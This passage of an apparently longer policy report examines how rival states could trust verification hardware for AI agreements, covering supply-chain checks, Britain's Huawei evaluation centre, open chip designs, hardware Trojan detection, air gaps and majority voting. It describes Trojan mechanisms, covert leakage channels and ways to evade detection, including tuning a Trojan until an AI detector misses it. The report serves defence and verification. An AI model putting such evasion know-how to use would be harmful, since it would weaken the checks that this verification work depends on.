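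Part-level tracking ties this list to individual units. Manufacturers identify parts by serial number, or by tiny variations between chips that are very difficult to copy, and log each transfer between companies. Some computer makers also sign a certificate that lists the parts in a specific machine. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software compares the certificate with the parts it detects. This can reveal a swapped memory module, but not an implant that never identifies itself to the computer.

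Weak tracking lets counterfeit parts into supply chains. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defense supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Many counterfeits are used chips removed from scrap, cleaned and relabeled as new. Buyers look for them by wiping the markings with solvent, X-raying the package, measuring the part's electrical behavior and opening a few samples. These methods catch forgers who want to save money, but an intelligence service could afford a substitute with the right markings and package and nearly the right behavior.

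The finished device then travels in a sealed container, sometimes with a courier. In acceptance tests on arrival, the buyer's staff check the seals and serial numbers, weigh and X-ray the device, compare its firmware with the approved copy, and test whether it gives the right outputs for known inputs. Checking the seals is probably the weakest of these steps, since Ledger wallets with implants reached customers through an authorized reseller.

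### Britain's vetting of Huawei

These checks are meant for suppliers that the buyer was willing to choose. The best-documented attempt to vet a supplier that the customer distrusted is Britain's examination of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later had the final say over which products the Huawei centre examined.

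The centre's building could hold all of Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its software. British government security teams and Huawei's headquarters had both approved the building, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). The board supervised the centre from 2014, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. One recruit failed the clearance that year and had to leave. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

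In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and weak cryptography. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. A supplier could also hide a backdoor among hundreds of ordinary mistakes and claim it was another mistake.

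The reviewers had more trouble showing that the code they read was the code in use. Network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files built from source code. If the centre could build a matching binary from the source code it held, it would know it had reviewed the right code. By the end of 2018, Huawei had a confirmed repeatable build for only one of four pilot products. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the networks could not provide.

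The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of the tools could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. A software bill of materials for such a product could have been misleading even if Huawei had filled it in honestly. The NCSC had first asked Huawei to keep proper track of its code and tools in 2010. In 2016 the NCSC reported many of the same defects, and Huawei rejected the findings. By 2019 the NCSC had concluded that there was "no end-to-end integrity in the products as delivered by Huawei".

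The next year went better. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* says that the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. But Huawei had treated this as a special project rather than a normal part of its build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The centre also had to analyze five versions of one 5G base station, because Britain's four operators were not all using the same one. Huawei said that these came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not use reviews done in other countries.

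*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that eight builds met the NCSC's standard in 2020, but that the overall quality of the products had not improved. Huawei was late with six of the nine hardware deliveries that the centre requested that year, though the board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's work. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. A Prover could obstruct the vetting of its hardware through similar delays and contracts, without openly refusing.

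A change in Huawei's supply chain then undid much of the work. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, requiring suppliers to have a license to make Huawei-designed chips with controlled American technology. The NCSC expected that Huawei would have to either redesign its products around other companies' processors or develop new design tools and factory equipment. In the second case the centre would have to examine the tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might never gain confidence in them. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending equipment to the centre, which then moved into a separate company so that it could continue its work.

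In October 2022 the UK government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The order, *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, cites the poor quality of the products and the untested tools. It also cites the Chinese state's ability to require Huawei's employees to follow its instructions without the company's knowledge. Even an honest company might therefore unknowingly ship equipment that had been tampered with, and a review of Huawei's code could not have removed that risk.

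Operators may still use some Huawei equipment, for example in fixed fiber networks, but the equipment and any updates other than emergency patches must be evaluated first. Updates to verification hardware would need similar checks, and Baker and colleagues want a secure way to revoke the designer's signing keys. The oversight board no longer exists, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The responsible ministry says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

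The Huawei case shows that a company from a distrusted state will sometimes open its source code to foreign government reviewers, at least when it wants access to a market, but that the reviewers may learn little from it. The centre needed about nine years to match even eight builds to their source code, and in 2019 its overseers expected it to need more people and skills to analyze Huawei's redesigned hardware. A network tap should be easier to review than a national telephone network, particularly if an agreement fixes one design and one firmware version. But an easier review would not address the British government's concern about the state behind the supplier.

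### Finding a supplier both sides accept

The Prover often has reason to distrust a supplier that the Verifier trusts. A Chinese official could object to an American tap on much the same grounds as Britain objected to Huawei. American law can compel companies to help intelligence agencies in secret, and the NSA has a documented history of intercepting network equipment.

A record of custody shows who held a device but little about what is inside it, so better records would not settle this disagreement. If one of those people altered the device, the record could still be complete and accurate. Records are more useful after somebody discovers tampering, because they narrow down where it could have happened. They may also deter insiders who expect an investigation.

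The parties could instead buy from a country that is allied with neither of them. Many of Crypto AG's customers chose it partly for that reason, so the parties would need to check a company's owners, managers and designers as well as where it is based. A small or older chip might have several possible sources, but an advanced chip would have far fewer, and even a factory in a neutral country would probably use American technology. The NCSC judged that Huawei would normally need decades to build chips and equipment largely without American technology.

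Dependence on American technology could undermine a neutral supplier. An American maker of design software could add a Trojan. The sanctions on Huawei also reached suppliers outside the United States through the American technology in their tools, so Washington could pressure a neutral factory without owning it. A Chinese Prover would have good reason to doubt that such a factory was neutral.

An international agency could buy the hardware in place of either government. Baker and colleagues think that Provers may more easily trust a third-party Verifier to act in good faith, but that it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to interview staff. An international agency would still need a factory and would have the same few to choose from.

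A more promising response is to let both sides monitor the same factory. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could oversee the manufacture and assembly of the devices it has to host. The small number of factories makes it hard to find a neutral one, but it also makes monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the AI chip supply chain as narrow and suitable for monitoring, and suggest watching fabrication plants as one way to locate the chips.

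Rival states have monitored each other's factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the plants but did not follow the missiles through production. Similar checks at the gates of a chip factory would be enough to count chips.

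To prevent a Trojan, inspectors would have to see far more. A chip goes through hundreds of steps over several weeks or months, mostly inside closed machines, and a malicious change to the dopants would look like any other treatment. Inspectors would need the masks, machine settings and test results, which foundries guard as trade secrets. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as one of the technically challenging options.

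Joint supervision would be easier during board assembly and firmware loading, because these stages take less time and inspectors can see and count the parts. Most of the confirmed physical tampering in the last section also involved components added or swapped after the chips left the foundry. Teams from both sides could watch the work, jointly seal each unit and travel with the crates. However, the Prover's team would have to know which parts belonged there to notice a wrong one, so the Verifier's supplier would have to show the Prover its design.

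## The case for open and jointly developed designs

If the Verifier's supplier has to show the Prover its design anyway, the two sides could base their trust on the design rather than on the supplier. Petrie and Aarne take this approach with flexHEG. They require that the system have no backdoors or deliberate flaws, and that third parties be able to verify that it works as expected, so that the Prover doesn't have to take the designer's word for it. They therefore want the guarantee processor to be open source, so anyone can read and test its design.

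The case for open designs is strongest when the people reading them distrust each other. The Prover's engineers can look for hidden ways to send data out while the Verifier's engineers look for ways to evade the checks, and neither team has to rely on the other's opinion. A backdoor would have to get past the people with the most reason to find it. It would also stay in the published files for years while search tools improved, and anyone who found it could show it publicly. An intelligence service might well decide that the risk of exposure was too great. Harack and colleagues count transparent infrastructure among the best practices for verification, with only the content of tests kept secret.

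Encryption provides the best evidence that open designs can work. The US government adopted the AES cipher after a public competition, which two Belgian cryptographers won in 2000. Andrew Huang, an engineer who designs open hardware, writes in *What It Is, Why I'm Doing It Now* (2026) that hundreds of cryptographers, including some from every nation state, have since tried to break it. AES now protects data in countries that trust each other little. But China and Russia still require their own ciphers for much official business, so a public design has not removed all suspicion.

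Openness also helped to expose Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator later found in Juniper's firewalls. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, used only the published standard to show that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that predicts the generator's output. The finding did little good because nobody had to act on it. Juniper added the generator to its firewalls the following year, and the standard stayed in force until after the Snowden disclosures.

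### Building a device together

Joint development goes further than publishing a finished design, which leaves reviewers to guess why an odd circuit is there. Co-designers can ask, and can insist on a simpler circuit if the answer is unconvincing. Each side can also demand that every constant come from a public source, such as the digits of pi. That rule would have excluded the unexplained constants in Dual_EC_DRBG.

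The best-known example comes from nuclear disarmament. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. A warhead's gamma rays reveal design details that its owner will not share. The partners therefore developed an information barrier, a box that measures the gamma rays, compares them with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or a red light.

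The partners assumed that neither would trust an information barrier that the other had designed alone. Engineers from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment developed the requirements and the design with Norwegian research institutes, including the Institute for Energy Technology and NORSAR. They tried out a prototype in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts, the British played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The barrier could confirm the source without revealing the measurement, and the inspectors could follow the mock weapon through its dismantling, but they had no way to prove that the object they started with was a real weapon. A second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, dealt with access to a more secure site, and later versions of the barrier were designed to detect plutonium.

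The UK–Norway Initiative is a precedent for joint design, but between NATO allies. A closer parallel to a US–Chinese agreement is the AVNG, a similar information barrier that grew out of a project begun in 1996 by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built it with American support and demonstrated it to American specialists in 2009, but no treaty has used it. Both devices also had a simpler function than a network tap, because they measured one object at a time and produced very little output. Sharing a design would also not be enough to show that the installed device matched it.

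Verification hardware for AI would probably need firmware updates, so joint control would have to continue after delivery. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals. If each side had a veto, neither could install a malicious change without the other's approval, but either could delay an urgent repair.

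### Levels of openness

A company can call a device open after publishing only a small part of its design. A circuit board's schematic shows how the parts connect, but each chip on the board also has its own design code, netlist and layout, and the layout depends on files that belong to the foundry. Make:'s *DIY Silicon* explains that a foundry's process design kit contains everything a designer needs to know to use that foundry's process. Designers also need libraries of ready-drawn cells, such as logic gates, memories and the circuits that drive the chip's external contacts. The talk *The State of Open Silicon* notes that process design kits are normally closed and covered by non-disclosure agreements.

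Three chip projects show how open a design can currently be. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust, the parts that a device's other security checks depend on. Baochip-1x is a small general-purpose computer on a chip.

| Level | What a reader can check with it | OpenTitan | Caliptra | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board schematic | Whether a board has extra parts or connections | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
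| Firmware source | What the start-up code does | Open | Open for Caliptra itself, not for the chip around it | Open |
| Design code | What the circuits should do | Open for the digital logic; analog parts and some memories closed | Open for Caliptra itself, not for the chip around it | Mostly open for circuits that compute; several other parts closed |
| Netlist | Whether the design software added anything | Closed for the manufactured chip | Closed | Closed |
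| Layout | Whether a finished chip has the right shapes | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Foundry's cell libraries | Whether the ready-drawn cells are sound | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Google and the British nonprofit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, an open security chip design, in 2019 with several other companies. A speaker in FOSDEM's *Sonata open source hardware and bitstream for evaluating CHERIoT* (2025) said that buyers have to treat closed security chips as "magic hardware". OpenTitan publishes its tests as well as its design code, so an outsider can repeat much of the checking. For analog parts, such as the clocks and the sensors that detect attacks, the project publishes only models that simulate their behavior.

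Caliptra is the nearest commercial equivalent to a device designed by rivals. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing it together in 2022 as a block that chip makers can build into data center processors. All four companies are American, so they are only commercial rivals. Caliptra also depends on the closed chip around it for memory and other basic services. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same arrangement for flexHEG, with the guarantee processor in a separate block whose design the maker could publish, because they think outsiders would struggle to audit one spread throughout an AI chip.

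Baochip-1x went on sale in March 2026, on a circuit board that costs $9.50. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, anyone can rebuild its start-up code from the source and get an identical file. Huawei managed this for only some of its products. The chip's closed parts include the internal bus that carries data around the chip, the USB transceiver, the clock generator and the voltage regulators. Huang, who helped to design the chip, compares these parts to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged, which a tester can check. He concedes that he can't rule out a backdoor in them. This would be a serious gap in a network tap, because a part that copied or changed the data passing through it would be enough for either side to compromise the tap.

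The Baochip also contains circuits that its owner can't use. Huang could not afford his own masks, so he put his processor in unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already developing. Every Baochip therefore carries Crossbar's processor, a proprietary design from the British company Arm. The manufacturer switches off Crossbar's features by setting fuses on the chip, which is standard practice in the industry. A Prover would still have to trust the fuses, or learn enough about the disabled circuits to be sure they are harmless.

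A few foundries have opened the lower levels too. The American company SkyWater released a kit for its 130-nanometer process in 2020, and GlobalFoundries released one for 180 nanometers in 2022. The German research institute IHP has also opened a 130-nanometer process. Smaller numbers generally mean smaller transistors, and the industry first used these generations around 2000. But these open processes let a designer publish everything down to the shapes on the chip. *ElemRV open source RISC-V microcontroller* reports that the maker of ElemRV, a family of small processors, does this.

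### How reviewers search a published design

Design code for a small device can be hundreds of thousands of lines long, and a Trojan may take up only a few dozen. A team at the University of Florida planted one to demonstrate *VeriChat* (2026), an AI assistant for hardware security engineers. They hid it in an S-box, a part of an encryption circuit that replaces each byte with another. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, the Trojan leaks the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time.

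Reviewers can start by asking what each part of the circuit is for. An S-box only looks up a value, so it needs no memory, but a trigger that waits for three bytes in a row has to remember how many it has received. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes how VeriChat had a standard tool count the memory elements in the design and found several that a plain S-box would never need. A few extra elements would be much harder to notice in a complete processor, which has many thousands of legitimate ones.

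Simulation runs the design as software before anyone makes a chip. Engineers can test it as they would a finished chip and also record which parts of the circuit never became active. Anyone who can read the code can also work out the trigger and try it. VeriChat did this, and the key leaked over eight steps.

Random testing could also have found this Trojan. Each step has about a six in a hundred million chance of hitting the trigger, so a simulator running 10,000 steps a second would need about half an hour on average, and a finished chip running a billion steps a second would need about a sixtieth of a second. Even at the chip's speed, guessing a 64-bit trigger could take centuries, so the demonstration was far from the hardest case.

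Formal verification can account for triggers that no tester would guess. Reviewers state a property, for example that the status light never depends on the key. Software then tries to prove that the property holds for every possible sequence of inputs, or to find a sequence that breaks it. In the demonstration, the software proved that the S-box could leak private data.

Such proofs quickly get harder as the circuit gets larger. A circuit with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Provers have shortcuts that avoid checking each state, but *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy, 2024) still lists this "state-space explosion" as a critical limitation. The reviewers also have to think of the right property to prove, since a proof about the status light would not rule out a leak through the timing of network packets.

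In *HardFails* (2019), Dessouky, Gens and colleagues studied how well people and tools together find bugs in processor designs. They planted realistic bugs in open-source designs, and 54 teams competed to find bugs in one of them. Some kinds of bug escaped both the formal tools and manual inspection. Most of these were ordinary design errors rather than Trojans, which an attacker would hide more carefully. The design of a network tap or a sensor would be much smaller than that of a modern processor, which should make a thorough search more realistic.

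Even a complete search of the design code would not reveal a Trojan added when software turns the code into a layout. Other software can check that a netlist does the same thing as the code it came from, and each side could run a checker that it trusts. With open design tools, the two sides might even generate the layout separately and compare the results. These tools are improving, and LibreCores (2026) reports that designers have already used version 3.0 of one of them, LibreLane, to prepare complete chips for the open IHP and GlobalFoundries processes. It also reports that Efabless, a company that had supported the earlier tool LibreLane builds on, has shut down. The open supply chain therefore still depends on a few small organizations.

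### What AI tools add

Language models can read design code much faster than people, and they have improved at finding Trojans. *LLM for SoC Security* (2023) reported that GPT-4 detected them with 81% accuracy, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had difficulty processing a whole encryption circuit at once. PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, gives a model at most a few worked examples, then prompts it to classify new code and explain the decision. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL reached up to 97% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2, a model that anyone can download.

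PEARL doesn't need a clean copy of the design for comparison, which would help a Prover reviewing a rival's new device. Its test sets are less encouraging, because a model may have seen both during its training. They were Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans made for research, and a set of small circuits that researchers have used as benchmarks since the 1980s. An average score also matters less when an attacker can run the same tool and keep revising the Trojan until the tool misses it.

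Badawy tested whether changing the code lowers such scores. On the original designs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every Trojan and raised no false alarms. After the changes, Gemini did just as well, but GPT-4o found only 85.7% of the Trojans. That figure equals six out of seven, so the test set may have been small. Both models were much worse at locating the payload than the trigger, and in the original designs they identified less than half of the payload's lines. All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better, but nobody has shown that they can find a Trojan that a state designed to evade them.

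VeriChat relies less on the model's own judgment because it looks up evidence in a library of 28,221 research papers and runs standard checking tools on the design. Help Net Security reports that a human expert rated its answers 87.73% accurate, and that it rejected 92% of prompts built around invented technologies. These scores measure how well it answers questions rather than how many Trojans it finds. The demonstration included only one Trojan, which the team had planted.

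An open design can also help test a closed chip. *COVERT* (2026) proposes using a language model to write programs that set off rare events inside a commercial processor, since a Trojan's trigger may depend on such events. The method identifies these events by studying an open-source processor that runs the same instructions. A Verifier could try it on a Prover's closed processor, but it could miss a Trojan in a part that the two designs don't share.

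### Review, bug bounties and secrecy

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will study it. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Freund found the backdoor after noticing that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should, not by reviewing the code. Part of the attack appeared only in the packaged files that people downloaded and was missing from the public source code.

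A treaty would give two governments a reason to pay for careful reviews, which a volunteer project like XZ lacked. Harack and colleagues favor bringing in more reviewers through open scrutiny and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Bounties work best when the person who finds a flaw has no more valuable use for it. Apple has offered $2 million for reports of the most serious attacks on its phones, but undetected control over a rival's verification system could be worth far more to a state. The two governments could make bounties more useful by also paying them for finding flaws planted as a test, which would show how often reviewers miss one.

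Keeping the design secret would delay an attack by the Prover but not prevent it, because the Prover would have the device in its own building for years and could study it in a state's laboratories. Secrecy would also stop the Prover's engineers from checking the device for spying. Some security specialists still prefer secrecy, because a published design also helps attackers, and certification schemes reward it. Huang explains that under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a flaw counts as less serious if it is harder to find and exploit, so an open chip can score worse than a closed one with the same flaw. That scoring makes some sense for a bank worried about thieves.

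### Huang's objection

The most serious objection comes from Huang, a supporter of open hardware who had designed an open-source laptop and edited chip masks himself. He concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that he had no inherent reason to trust either. bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* sets out his reasoning, starting with how people come to trust software.

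Experts can review a program and publish its hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Users can compute the hash of their own copy just before they run it, and if the two match, the experts' review applies to that copy. Hardware has no equivalent check, because a user can confirm that the design files are the ones the experts reviewed, but not that a particular chip was made from them. Fully checking a modern chip requires taking it apart layer by layer or using an X-ray microscope the size of a building. The first method destroys the chip, so the user has to rely on a different one, and the second leaves other people a chance to tamper with the chip between the check and its use. Altered hardware could also report a false hash, which would undermine the software check.

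Huang is right that publishing the files doesn't protect a device against a dishonest foundry, a substituted part or an implant. It does help against a malicious design, which comparing a chip with its layout would not reveal. His conclusion also fits an individual buyer better than a government. A government can afford to open many devices, but it needs the files to compare them with.

His own answer was to design hardware that people can check. He argues that a device should be as simple as possible, and that its owner should check all of it, not just the processor, and should create the secret keys and seal the device after inspecting it. He considers OpenTitan valuable but insufficient, because a sound security chip can't protect a user from a backdoor in the keyboard or screen. Verification hardware has two parties instead of one owner, so both would have to take part in inspecting and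 sealing it.

For the processor, Huang chose an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Someone who tampers with it in the factory can't easily predict where the user will place any particular function, and Huang proposed randomizing the placement to make this harder. A Trojan large enough to work wherever the functions ended up would make the chip visibly bigger in an X-ray. The user can also inspect the configuration file much like software. But the chip Huang chose, from the American company Xilinx, is closed. He also described randomization as easy to add but not complete protection. It doesn't cover the fixed parts of the chip, such as the circuits that load the configuration.

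With the Baochip, he returned to the problem of checking that a chip matches its design files. An attacker could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a chip of this size without changing its dimensions or noticeably raising its power use, and could keep that memory switched off until the chip received a secret sequence. Malicious code could remain there undetected while the owner checked the rest of the memory. The Baochip's package allows the silicon to be photographed in infrared without damage, and the published design code lists every memory block the chip should contain. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports that the blocks visible on the chip match the list.

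Huang estimates that this check reduces the hidden memory an attacker could add from several kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes. He thinks an infrared scan would probably also reveal an extra row in an existing block, but he can't be certain of that when the attacker works inside the foundry. A few dozen bytes could still hold a copy of a secret key, but the attacker would need more circuitry to hide the row and use the key, and that circuitry would also have to escape the inspection.

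Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar case after the hardware wallet thefts in "A Shallow Dive into Open-source Chip Design" (November 26, 2026). According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*, he argued that publishing the design code is not enough, because another engineer could use it to build a chip that does the same job but with a different physical layout. To check a particular chip, an auditor needs the layout files that describe its physical structure. None of the three projects in the table publishes those files for its manufactured chips.

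Мінфін's *Чипи можуть красти криптовалюту непомітно* (2026) says that Buterin would leave the checking to manufacturers, distributors, researchers, journalists and civil groups rather than to ordinary buyers. Some of these checkers would need expensive equipment that destroys the chip. Designers could make the work easier by dividing a chip into blocks that auditors can test separately. He expects the market to split between fast chips with closed designs and slower ones that buyers can check.

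He suggests about 25 nanometers as a realistic long-term goal for open manufacturing. Existing open processes are well behind that, and SkyWater's documentation still describes its kit as an experimental preview not meant for production. Chips made this way could probably handle a power sensor or sign its readings. Hashing all the traffic at the edge of a data center would take many circuits working in parallel. Re-running AI training would be out of reach, so for that the two sides would have to persuade the makers of leading AI chips and their foundries to open files they guard as trade secrets.

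## The case for simple, confined and duplicated devices

Vetting suppliers and using open designs are both ways to get unaltered devices. Another approach is to limit the harm altered devices can do, on the assumption that some will get through.

The argument is that tampering with a chip is easier than ruling out tampering. An attacker has to change only a few of a modern chip's billions of transistors, while an inspector has to rule out every possible change, including kinds that nobody has published. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, describe an arms race that seems to favor the attackers, because new Trojans quickly get around each method of detection or prevention. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend several layers of defense because no single check is sufficient. The most conclusive inspections also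 tend to destroy the chip. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), laboratories usually reserve these inspections for small samples, risky batches and devices already under suspicion.

If nobody can prove that a complex device is free of Trojans, a system that works only with clean devices can fail because of one undetected Trojan. Supporters of simple, confined and duplicated devices would rather build a system that tolerates a few Trojans. They would keep each device simple, so that there are few places to hide a Trojan, and confine it, so that a Trojan cannot send data out. Where a single false result would do serious damage, they would compare results from several devices made by different manufacturers.

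### A radiation detector with a 1970s processor

Designers of information barriers, devices that check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design, have aimed for simplicity since the late 1980s but mostly failed to achieve it. One American system needed five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) argue that thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted device mainly because of a lack of trust in the electronics.

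They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors and runs at a million clock cycles a second. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit from the pictures and built a working copy out of separate transistors. It may be the best-understood processor at the level of individual transistors.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such a chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult. It is also too old to be a likely target, because someone in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that went unnoticed for more than forty years and happened to work against a device that had not yet been designed.

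The detector contains a crystal that flashes when a gamma ray hits it. An expansion card converts the brightness of each flash into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer counts how often each number occurs. It stops after 262,144 flashes, which would take two or three minutes in a typical inspection. The program then merges the 256 counts into twelve groups and compares them with a template, a measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine:

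χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count in group i for the object under inspection, and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A larger total means a worse match.

For the test, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little cesium-137 added stood in for a fake. The researchers measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The Apple's spectra were essentially the same as those from a modern commercial system. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so engineers from both sides could read every instruction.

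The argument from age applies only to parts that really are old. The two expansion cards were new designs, factories still make the 6502, and a forger could hide a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest using an X-ray microscope to compare the chip with the known circuit, or finding a way to confirm its age. They have also considered storing the program and the template on punched cards, which people can inspect by eye.

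The argument is weaker for newer chips, even though hardly anyone was proposing AI verification devices before 2023, because some backdoors work without their makers foreseeing how customers will use the chip. A weakened random number generator, for example, exposes the keys of any device that relies on it. Intelligence agencies had good reasons to want such backdoors long before 2023, but fewer in the 1970s, when processors like the 6502 mostly went into home computers and games.

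A warhead detector also has less to do than a sensor in a data center. Both sides can stand beside the detector during the measurement and read the result from a light. A sensor that runs unattended for months has to store its readings and sign them, so it needs a secret key and somewhere safe to keep it. An old processor could still take the measurements if the readings came slowly enough. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds for each reading, which limits it to 20,000 a second.

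### Air gaps and limits on data

The Prover can confine a device without knowing what is inside it. The simplest form of confinement is an air gap, which means the device has no connection to any outside network. If the device has to send reports, the Prover can physically limit how much data they contain. Baker and colleagues add that the Prover may know which tests the Verifier will run, in which case it can work out part of the report in advance and check that the report contains nothing unexpected.

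A tight limit on a device's output is very effective against the theft of large files. Suppose a device may send only one pass-or-fail result an hour, which is one bit of information. Even if a Trojan controlled every result, it would need more than 900 million years to leak a one-terabyte AI model. However, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under 11 days, so the Prover should also keep small secrets away from the device.

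The Prover can enforce the limit with walls and guards. In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues describe, the Prover would block stray wires and might surround the room with a metal cage that stops radio signals. Its guards would check that nobody carries out a storage device, and its staff would watch the operators' screens. The Verifier could still bribe a guard, but the Prover already runs that risk in its own data centers.

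Some permitted messages can carry hidden ones. Many digital signatures include a random number, for instance, and an altered device could choose numbers that encode stolen data. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues mostly avoids this problem because it sends only hashes. A hash depends entirely on its input, which the Prover has, so the Prover can recompute each hash and compare.

To make the comparison, the Prover needs a copy of what the gateway sent. It gets one from a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber between two outgoing fibers and contains no processor or code. The hashes then pass through a device belonging to the Prover, which sends them on at fixed times so that their timing carries no message. The Verifier uses another splitter to check that this device didn't change them. The gateway also has to overwrite certain fields in ordinary network traffic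 with random numbers. Either side could use those numbers to send messages if it chose them alone, so the two sides generate them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

No processor in the gateway therefore has to be one that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues' claim that the design avoids the whole problem of supply-chain integrity seems too strong, because each side still relies on its own components, and the Verifier's hash processor would sit in the Prover's building. If the Prover replaced it with one that skipped some of the traffic, the splitters would copy an incomplete set of hashes.

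Confinement protects the Prover much better than the Verifier. It stops most leaks, and it prevents the Verifier from sending a shutdown command to thousands of devices over a network. It doesn't stop a Trojan triggered by a timer. If a tap reads customers' requests, the Verifier could also pose as a customer and hide a trigger in a request. A Trojan in a tap that only receives a copy of the light from a splitter can't block the original signal, but one in a gateway that all traffic passes through can.

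Confinement does not prevent false readings, because a device can wrongly report compliance while staying within every limit on its data. An air gap may make false readings harder to detect. One way to check a device's firmware is to send it queries at random times and require fast answers, but Baker and colleagues point out that this may not work across an air gap.

### Voting between processors

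Duplicating devices is one way to deal with false readings. Petrie and Aarne propose buying guarantee processors, the chips that check an AI chip's work in flexHEG, from several manufacturers. The processors would all run the same instructions, and the system would compare their outputs. With three processors, it could use the output that any two agreed on. Aircraft makers already do this to guard against accidental faults. The Boeing 777's main flight computer repeats each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote.

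Suppose each of three processors independently has a 10% chance of containing a Trojan. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1%. Majority voting therefore reduces the risk to the Verifier's result from 10% with a single processor to 2.8%.

Duplication might appeal less to the Prover, because one compromised processor can be enough to leak data, and the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that using several makers may also increase the risk of one processor sabotaging the AI chip. Voting can overrule a wrong answer but can't undo a leak, so the Prover would probably want strict confinement before it agreed to duplication.

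These figures assume that the processors' risks are independent, which is unlikely if their makers share a foundry, design software or a supplier of ready-made blocks. In the table, each processor's risk stays at 10%, but the share of it that comes from a common cause varies.

| Arrangement | Majority corrupted | At least one corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% |
| Three, with independent risks | 2.8% | 27.1% |
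| Three, with a 5% chance that a common cause corrupts all of them | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Three, with all of the risk from a common cause | 10% | 10% |

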